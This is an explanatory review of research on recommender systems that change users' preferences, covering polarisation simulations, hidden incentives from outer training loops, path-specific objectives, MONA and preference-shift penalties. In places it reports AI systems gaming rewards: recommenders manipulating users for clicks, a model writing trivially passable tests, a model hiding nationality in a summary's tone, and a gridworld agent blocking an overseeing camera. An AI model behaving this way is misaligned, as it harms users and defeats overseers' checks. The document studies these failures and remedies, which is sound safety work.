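The polarised reader resembles the gridworld user who came to like rocks, but Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that user tampering has a different causal structure from tampering with a reward function. Their recommender's reward function gives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Recommendations change the probability that a given article produces a click, which is part of the transition function in an MDP. They don't alter the reward function, and they don't falsify its input, because every click is real.

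Because of this difference, they argue, remedies for reward function tampering don't carry over. Two of the gridworld agents evaluate the future using their present reward function. A recommender that did so would still count one point per click, and its best plan for the strong left-wing reader would still earn 14.8 points instead of 12. Other gridworld agents treat feedback as evidence about an unknown reward and avoid steering that evidence. This approach doesn't help either, because the designer has already specified the reward as clicks, so the recommender has nothing left to learn about it.

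The argument depends on how the designer defines the reward. If the reward were readers' ratings of their feeds, a change in a reader's standards would count as a change in the reward function, as with the programmer who came to accept broken code.

The 2021 version concluded that a safe design would need a measure of success independent of any observable engagement, and that a recommender built only with reinforcement learning is therefore "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". The revised version recommends "significant caution" until developers find workable protections. It also suggests a combined system in which reinforcement learning serves other interests, such as those of content creators, but isn't used in the part that represents the user. The later position is easier to defend, because the recommender that Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed,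 which is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a reader's original tastes, still relies on engagement data but gains nothing by polarising her.

### Do opposing views polarise people?

Evans and Kasirzadeh built the polarising effect into the simulation, which they describe as a significant simplification. Their experiment therefore shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover and use such an effect without being given any information about it. It does not show that real readers respond this way, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

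The rule is based mainly on a field experiment on Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans and offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposite side. Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the messages, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

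The simulation departs from this finding in several ways. It gives left-wing readers the same backlash as right-wing ones, although Bail and colleagues found a significant effect only among Republicans. It also models the backlash as a greater willingness to click on articles from one's own side, whereas they measured opinions about policy and did not measure clicks. The speed of the simulated change is also hard to justify, since 11 articles raise a reader's click probability by 80 percent, while the account in the study posted about 700 messages over a month.

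Bail and colleagues warn against assuming that opposing views polarise people in every setting. They paid their participants to read messages that people might otherwise ignore, and they couldn't rule out that seeing more political messages, from either side, had caused the change.

Most later experiments found no backlash. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) designed a study that should have produced one. For 12 days, they had liberals read articles from Breitbart and two other very conservative sites, and conservatives read articles from Mother Jones and two other very left-wing ones. Of the 958 participants, 639 were assigned this reading. Their views on five issues, including immigration and gun control, did not become more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. Hostility towards people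 with different views rose slightly on some issues, but the increase disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants read only about six articles each, which is far less exposure than a month of tweets.

In other studies, opposing content brought people closer together. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found that opposing news on Facebook reduced hostility towards the other party but had no detectable effect on political opinions. In late 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Josh Kalla recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to watch CNN. The group reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent identified as Republican, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Bail's result would predict a backlash among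 such viewers, but the resulting paper, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, reports that their attitudes moderated. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the wider field, describes experiments in which people's opinions became more extreme after they talked in like-minded groups, while talking in mixed groups reduced their hostility.

The tone of the content may explain some of the disagreement. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which issue mattered most to them and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against their position. Brief, neutral arguments didn't harden attitudes, and longer ones written in the first person weakened them somewhat. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments attacked the participant's position with open contempt. If this is right, a recommender would gain little by showing left-wing readers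 ordinary right-wing journalism. It might still gain by showing them the most insulting right-wing posts, which are easier to find on social media than in a newspaper.

### Changing the rule

Polarisation also appears in simulations built on the opposite assumption about readers. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), users' opinions drift towards whatever they see. The recommender maximises engagement by matching each user's current opinion, and the population settles into a polarised state. The paper proposes countering this by showing users some content they disagree with, but such content polarises readers under Evans and Kasirzadeh's rule. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), which models both reactions, more varied content reduces division if people move towards the views they encounter and increases it if they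 recoil from them.

The choice of rule also affects whether user tampering is visible. Suppose that each left-wing article makes a left-wing reader fonder of left-wing articles. A recommender that knows her tastes will always show her left-wing articles, as it would if her tastes were fixed. The policies π and π′ then agree, so there is no exploitation under the definition, even though she ends up just as polarised. Tampering is visible in Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender because it has to pass through a phase of unpopular recommendations. A recommender whose most popular content is also its most polarising would have no such phase.

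People's opinions may also be harder to change than either rule assumes. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users whose opinions and recommendations affect each other, and found that many of the stances a recommender could promote did little to change opinions. If most content has no effect, a learning system has fewer ways to gain by changing opinions, and would need more experience to find them.

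Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds directly on the 2021 study. Sparr simulated users who held political beliefs along a continuous scale and could leave the platform, and deliberately gave agents rewards that encouraged them to manipulate these users. This addresses the risk that somebody uses a recommender to shift public opinion on purpose. It can't confirm the 2021 study's finding that a recommender rewarded only for clicks would learn to manipulate users.

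A more recent approach replaces the hand-written rule with language models that play the users. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reports ten runs on networks of 100 such users. Users who received recommendations became more polarised than those who interacted only with their neighbours, by 0.05 to 0.12 on the study's measure, under all four recommendation methods tested. But they also saw more content, and the differences became smaller when the researchers equalised the amount. The study doesn't test whether a recommender would learn to polarise users for later reward. Its results also can't replace evidence about people, because the language models may have learned their reactions to political argument from text about polarisation.

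Polarisation would also be harder to identify on a real platform, because the profiling phase can look like the polarising one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a temporary change to a feed generates new data about the user. If the recommender had underestimated her interest in a topic, briefly showing her more of it reveals that interest, and the system keeps recommending more. Her clicks change permanently although her tastes stay the same. In the simulation, Evans and Kasirzadeh could look up each reader's true click probabilities at every step. A platform has only the clicks, so it would need a separate measure of users' preferences to distinguish a change in a reader's tastes from an improvement in its estimate of them.

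## Training methods that hide or remove the incentive to change users

Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender polarised its simulated readers because its training counted clicks many steps ahead. A recommender trained only on the present step should have no incentive to change its users. However, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that adding a second layer of training can make such a recommender change its users more, even though its performance measure stays the same.

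Krueger and colleagues' recommender predicts what users will click and is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's incoming data that its own behaviour causes. For example, inflammatory articles might change who the users are by driving away moderate readers. A false story might change what the same users want to read by seeming more credible after they have seen it once. Driving moderate readers away isn't preference tampering, since nobody's preferences change. It is closer to the customer service agent that withheld the rating link from belligerent customers. Some shifts are welcome. For instance, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing the collisions it predicts.

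### How an outer training loop reveals a hidden incentive

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would, with enough capacity and training, pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A myopic recommender has an incentive to make its users more predictable, because this would raise its later accuracy, but the incentive is hidden if nothing in its training connects today's recommendation with next week's accuracy. Developers who don't realise that their training method hides an incentive may reveal it by changing the method.

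Population-based training is one such change. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the selection between learners is the outer loop. The inner loop may be entirely myopic, but if a learner improves its own future circumstances by chance, it scores well later and the outer loop copies it.

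Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of this, which they call a unit test. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and adds 1 to its next reward:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to change a later state, as a recommender does when it reshapes a user, so a supposedly myopic learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

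With a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, the agents almost always defected. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners) with short intervals between selections. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it. A second test, in which a learner had to predict two random numbers, gave a similar result. The best prediction for both was 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners under population-based training often predicted one number wrongly to make the other easier to predict.

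A longer effective horizon explains only part of this, since agents also failed when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop was also picking up a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier move, which makes cooperating now look better than it is. They found the same problem in Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, where the agent ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when they started the agent with a memory of a badly rewarded defection and a favourable first state, but it shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

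### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner invests in its environment, the benefit raises the score of the next learner to arrive instead of its own. For this to work fully, there must be more copies than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores. In both unit tests, context swapping brought behaviour close to that of learners without an outer loop, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. It worked least well with 10 learners and selection after every step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

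Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, more often from the types most loyal to the site, and a small neural network chooses the top article. That user type becomes more interested in that type of article, and its loyalty rises in proportion to its interest in the article. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

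The recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy could explain much of this, because an accurate recommender keeps showing each type of user the same articles, and the simulation makes users fonder of whatever they see. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, those with the outer loop had changed their users more than those without it, but at low accuracy they had changed them less. This is fairly good evidence that the outer loop favoured recommenders for changing their users, though only in a simulation where users were designed to change. The result also required the mix of users to change faster than their interests.

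Context swapping didn't reduce the shift in this simulation. The 20 user populations start out identical but grow apart, so a recommender that moves between them is repeatedly given users its predictions no longer fit.

Real recommenders have outer loops too. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at YouTube in which Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a video-ranking model, including its reward. The ranking model trains on what users do within a session, but the system chooses between candidate designs by running live tests of long-term engagement, which takes days or weeks to measure. One reward written by the language models raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent and a metric for the page where it ran by 0.17 percent. *AgentX* (2026) describes another industrial recommender whose automated redesign relies on delayed results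 from live tests.

If the same users stay with one candidate throughout a live test, a candidate that changes their tastes in the first week can benefit in the second, whatever the ranking model's horizon. Wang and colleagues don't report any measure of users' preferences, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens. Their outer loop also selects less strongly than population-based training, because it chooses between designs and doesn't copy the trained networks.

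### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Context swapping treats all changes to the environment alike. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead has the designer name the parts of the world that an agent must not use as a means to its reward. The paper calls such a part delicate state if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Ranking them from best to worst may be unethical, and a designer who tried might get the ranking wrong. An asset's price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid deliberately influencing it.

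A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if it had no effect on the delicate state. The designer first picks a default action and estimates how the delicate state would develop after it. The agent then maximises

U(a, Z_default)

where a is the action under consideration, U is the total reward, and Z_default is the delicate state as it would have been after the default action. Everything else in the world responds to a as usual. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path that runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward and leaves the other paths in place.

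A comment beneath Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) contains an example that works well with two steps. A recommender shows a user two posts in a row, and she leaves the site if she doesn't click on the first. She clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes her so keen on pandas that she is certain to click on another. The expected numbers of clicks are

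cats, then cats: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

pandas, then pandas: 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80

An ordinary recommender therefore shows pandas. Suppose the designer declares her tastes delicate and holds them at their starting point. The value of the cat posts is still 0.75, but the panda posts are worth only 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. The recommender shows cats, because creating a taste for pandas no longer raises the value it calculates. The calculation still includes her leaving if she doesn't click, since her presence on the site isn't delicate. The platform loses 0.05 expected clicks. With five posts the loss would be much larger, since pandas would bring 2 clicks and cats about 0.97.

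The recommender also has no incentive to keep her tastes as they are. If a friend had already made her keen on pandas, it would show her panda posts. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the same behaviour with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. But if a random move pushes the person in, the agent then takes the short path, because it can respond to a change that it had no incentive to cause.

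To estimate what would have happened by default, the designer can simulate a trusted policy, as in the counterfactual agent from the rocks-and-diamonds world, or predict how the delicate state tends to develop by itself. The simplest choice is to freeze the state at its present value, as Everitt and colleagues do with their recommender, whose reward is the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences.

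Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, over 100 runs. They declared users' interests delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may earn loyalty by serving people well. Each version slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15 percent to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests changed more.

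They applied the path-specific objective to the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders. If a platform trained its ranking model on a path-specific objective but chose between versions by their real clicks, that outer loop could reveal the incentive again.

### Influence without an incentive

The users' interests kept changing under all three versions, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat. In the panda example, suppose reading one cat post raises the probability of clicking on the next from 0.5 to 0.9. A recommender with a path-specific objective still shows cats as before, and the user becomes much fonder of cats. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies a common type of recommender that also treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them.

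Krueger and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because a system with an incentive to preserve people's preferences might obstruct changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But it is safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. However, they concede that stability is hard to prove, and that it fails if the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise her.

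Armstrong and Gorman describe a further problem that can arise even if the designer has named the right state. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, concludes that maces are better than swords, and buys one. To prevent this, the designer freezes the player's ranking of the weapons when predicting purchases. But a player who watches a mace in use also learns how to fight with one. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the data, so the data don't show which of them leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes the purchase to the skill, freezing the ranking has no effect and the system keeps promoting maces. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong called this more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating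 the ranking on purpose.

The usefulness of a path-specific objective depends on the accuracy of its causal diagram. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that it is often unclear which variables and arrows a diagram of a real training set-up should contain. Beliefs are also hard to observe. When an action has effects over several steps, experiments alone can't establish what reward it would have brought if the delicate state had been unaffected, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

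The designer must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The system can still use anything the designer leaves out as a means to its objective. For example, if the designer protects a reader's political opinions but forgets her trust in other news sources, the recommender still has an incentive to undermine that trust when doing so keeps her on the site.

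### MONA

A Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar later developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which trains an agent on one step at a time. An overseer's approval makes up for the lost foresight by reflecting how useful each action is likely to be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

The team tested the method in three settings:

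- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better.
- A language model removes the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decides on the loan from the edited text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Under MONA it didn't.
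- A gridworld agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. An ordinary agent blocks the camera and pushes in a second box. With MONA, it pushes in one.

These are all tests of multi-step reward hacking. The easy ones resemble preference tampering because the model first lowers the standard and then meets it, but none of the settings includes a person whose preferences can change.

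MONA may work less well where people are involved. It doesn't prevent reward hacking in a single step, so it can't prevent sycophancy, where a flattering reply earns its reward at once. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a standard model of human preferences, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, sometimes favoured replies that could disempower the user over alternatives that couldn't. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate ratings is itself a problem because it favours instant gratification. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

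The approval can also bring the original incentive back. In the loan setting, the team tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. If an overseer approved posts according to the total clicks they were likely to bring, the panda post would win by 0.80 to 0.75 even though the recommender was myopic. The overseer would have to judge whether acquiring the taste was good for the user, and path-specific objectives are meant to avoid that judgement.

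*MONA* doesn't recommend the method for current systems, because developers can still usually detect and correct their reward hacking. A follow-up by Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returns to the gridworld with the camera. In the original published data, the agent hacked its reward 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, so it may have been too incompetent to hack its reward. Heath suggests a future test on recommenders that gradually shift their users' preferences, and expects the main difficulty to be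 creating an approval score that captures what users genuinely value.

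## Forecasting preference shifts and penalising them

Farquhar and colleagues found on the simulated news site that removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues propose that a platform should forecast these changes before it releases a new recommender, and train the recommender to avoid causing suspicious ones. This requires a model of how users' preferences change and a standard for judging which changes are suspicious.

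### Inferring preferences from choices

A platform's records contain the slates a user saw (the lists of items on offer) and the item she chose from each. They don't contain her preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent her preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item she chooses as another list, xₜ. Her engagement with the item is the product xₜ·uₜ, which is high when the item matches her preferences. To get from choices to preferences, they assume a choice model:

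P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) × exp(β x·u)

Here P(s = x) is the share of slate s made up of items like x, and β controls how consistently she picks what suits her. When β is 0, she picks at random from the slate, and when it is very high, she almost always picks the best match.

They then train a neural network on the records. The network uses a user's slates and choices so far to estimate how likely each possible set of preferences is at the next step. The choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual choices. The network can therefore learn how preferences change without observing them directly.

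To forecast the effect of a new recommender on a user, the platform lets the recommender choose a slate, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds the slate and the choice to her history, and repeats the cycle. Averaging over many runs gives her expected preferences at each later step.

A forecast that starts today misses any change the existing recommender has already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a further one to simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. The penalty depends on these simulations, which were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates in their tests.

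### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name some preference shifts they trust, which they call "safe", and treat any large departure from these as a warning, without trying to define a harmful shift. One safe shift is no shift at all, where the user keeps her initial preferences u₀. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Nobody has data on such a user, so the researchers substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

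They measure the distance between the shift caused by a recommender π and a safe shift as

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ^π − xₜ·uₜ^safe]

where xₜ is the item she chooses under π. The distance is large if her choices suit the preferences she has developed much better than the ones she would have had under the safe shift. A recommender that makes a user keen on pandas and then shows her pandas would score badly. But D isn't a distance in the usual sense. It can be negative, and it overlooks any change in taste that makes no difference to the items she chooses.

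Subtracting ν₁ times the distance from her initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from her random-feed preferences turns the engagement at each step into

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ·uₜ^π + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ^rnd

If ν₁ + ν₂ is less than 1, dividing by the first coefficient gives the penalised objective:

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ^π + ν₁′ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ·uₜ^rnd]

The recommender now scores highest when it shows items that suit the user as she is, as she was and as she would have become with a random feed. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight, which means ν₁ and ν₂ were one third. Unlike a path-specific objective, this objective still rewards engagement that comes from changed preferences, so it can outweigh the incentive to change them but doesn't remove that incentive.

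### Users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with true preferences only in a simulation. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, which runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposite directions. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

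The consistency parameter β peaks at 80 degrees, with a value of 1, and at 270 degrees, with a value of 4. Users near these points choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This builds in an earlier claim about social media by Russell, one of the paper's authors, that predictable users are worth more. At each step, users also tend to adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy, based on the current slate. Together, these rules make the two peaks attractors.

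The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. They then trained recommenders with a discount factor of 0 (myopic) or 0.99 (long-horizon), with and without the penalty. At first they gave the recommenders direct access to the simulated users and their true preferences, so that forecasting errors couldn't affect the results.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-feed preferences | Sum |
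|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender concentrated its users around the attractor at 270 degrees, while a random feed let them drift towards the one at 80 degrees. The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but the items users chose were worth nothing overall when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender also pushed users towards 270 degrees, but less strongly.

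With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts. Engagement fell by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and ended up below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. The recommended items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Users' tastes had still moved, and the recommender was partly serving tastes they no longer had.

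With equal weights, the penalised recommender is trained to maximise exactly this sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but not whether the sum is a good measure of users' interests. Carroll and colleagues offer the sum as a hedge between several reasonable definitions of value.

### Training on forecast users

A real platform can't observe its users' true preferences, and letting a partly trained recommender experiment on them would be risky. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training with users simulated by the learned networks. They also tested how well the networks could evaluate the trained recommenders.

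| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Forecast sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, unpenalised | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on forecast users, unpenalised | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on forecast users, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Penalised training worked almost as well on forecast users as on true ones. The forecasts scored both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. They reversed the order of the two penalised recommenders, whose true sums were close. However, they greatly overestimated the scores of the unpenalised recommenders. The unpenalised recommender trained on forecast users had a predicted score of 1.48 under random-feed preferences, but its true score was −1.83. A platform that used a fixed threshold instead of a ranking could have approved it.

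The training records probably contributed to these errors. Half the records came from a recommender that showed an evenly mixed slate 80 percent of the time, and the rest came from one that picked at random among more concentrated slates. The records therefore included plenty of behaviour close to the random baseline but none from a recommender pursuing long-term engagement. A commercial platform might have the opposite problem, with many records from engagement-seeking recommenders and few from random ones.

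A recommender trained on forecasts may also learn to exploit their errors, which would be a form of specification gaming. It could then keep the estimated penalty low while still shifting real users' preferences. The penalised recommender showed no sign of this, since its forecast score was slightly below its true score, but the simulation was small, with only six kinds of slate to choose from.

### What choices can't reveal

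The method depends heavily on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues think the problem is too hard without one, because a change in what someone clicks could come from a change in her preferences or in how she acts on them. Even with the right choice model, different estimates of her preferences can predict the same choices.

They tried a choice model with the wrong values of β and found that the estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, although larger errors in β made them worse. The worse models also predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could compare candidate models by how well they predict choices. This only helps if the true model is close to the candidates, all of which assume that a user's choice depends only on the slate and her current preferences.

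Real users break that assumption. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it. If a platform changes its recommender and users adapt like this, the network could record a shift in taste that never happened.

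The same error is possible when a recommender discovers an interest its users already had. In the experiment behind *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a short-video platform showed users clips of celebrities urging them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. A network given only the clicks might classify the interest in celebrities as one the campaign had created.

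### A random feed is still a feed

The natural-shift baseline is meant to show what would have happened without the recommender's influence, but it relies on random recommendations, which also influence people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that users tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if most of the available videos are inflammatory, most of the recommended ones will be too. Carroll and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem by spreading content evenly around the circle.

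The invented reader who acquires a taste for outrage after five outrage articles shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose a random feed gives her equal numbers of cookery articles, misleading headlines and outrage articles. She will have seen about five outrage articles after 15 recommendations, so her "natural" taste changes halfway through the 30 recommendations. Suppose also that reward comes from satisfied reading and the three terms have equal weight. Thirty outrage articles then score 18 under the taste they produce, 3 under her original taste and 15 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.7 = 12 under her random-feed taste, for a total of 33. Thirty cookery articles score 9 under each, for a total of 27, so the penalised recommender still gives her outrage. If the random feed had not changed her taste, outrage would have scored only 24 and the recommender would have chosen cookery.

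Both baselines also penalise welcome changes. A listener who comes to love opera through good recommendations has moved away from her initial preferences, and probably from those she would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, but say they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* is more critical. It warns that using initial preferences as the baseline can lock people into them, and that using natural shifts means giving up on helping people do better than they would have done alone.

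Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with a limit. At each step they compare the user's expected preferences under a recommender π with those under a baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[uₜ | π], E[uₜ | π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. The recommender may pursue its other goals only if no single Δ(t) exceeds a maximum and their total stays within a budget. Under a penalty, enough extra engagement can pay for any shift, whereas a limit rules out large shifts altogether. However, comparing averages can hide a serious effect. If a recommender is equally likely to push a reader to the far left or the far right, her expected position stays in the middle and Δ(t) may be 0.

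Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. For an educational system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no intervention. They concede that a no-intervention baseline fails where a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Their proposal is purely formal, and they haven't tested it on data.

### Estimates from real people

Some of what the method needs can be measured. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed paid participants comics from five series and asked them to rate each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups saw the same number from each series in different orders. After less than half an hour, the average rating for one series differed by 0.57 points between the groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.84. Because the researchers assigned the order at random, this is good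 evidence that recommendations can change how much people enjoy an item, though the effect may be temporary, such as boredom with repetition.

Larger datasets cover longer periods but provide less evidence about causes. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures how much the mix of product categories in each user's Amazon reviews changes from one period to the next, and finds large changes for most users. But someone who reviews a phone case in March and headphones in June may have the same tastes throughout. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) also infers shifts, such as a reader's falling interest in children's books, from records of real behaviour. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* notes that this work mainly addresses shifts with outside causes. Both systems use their estimates to keep up with users' changing preferences, and neither penalises a recommender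 for changing them.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer to separating the influence of recommendations from viewers' tastes. It fits a model of both to real choices on Netflix, and uses it to simulate what people would watch if the catalogue were different. This could help replace the assumed choice model with an estimated one, but it would still leave open how recommendations change the tastes themselves. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) designs recommendations around changing tastes, but assumes both the choice model and the way tastes change.

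The most direct way to measure preferences is to ask people repeatedly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings, mostly of 52 everyday preferences. Before a planned event in their lives, participants also rated six preferences that they thought it might affect. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may come from inconsistent survey answers, but the results suggest that preferences can change a lot within weeks without a recommender's influence. Using fixed initial preferences as the baseline would make all such changes suspect.

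Li and colleagues tested language models on simulated users, whose preferences they knew, because a real conversation history can fit several different sequences of preferences. When a life event had changed a preference but the user hadn't stated the new one, all 25 models tended to fall back on the old one. Adding a single sentence that told the model about the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

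There appears to be no public report of a platform that estimates how its recommender changes users' preferences and penalises the recommender for those changes. Such an estimate would need random assignment, as in the comics study, and repeated surveys, like those of Li and colleagues, over a period long enough to tell a lasting change of taste from a passing mood.

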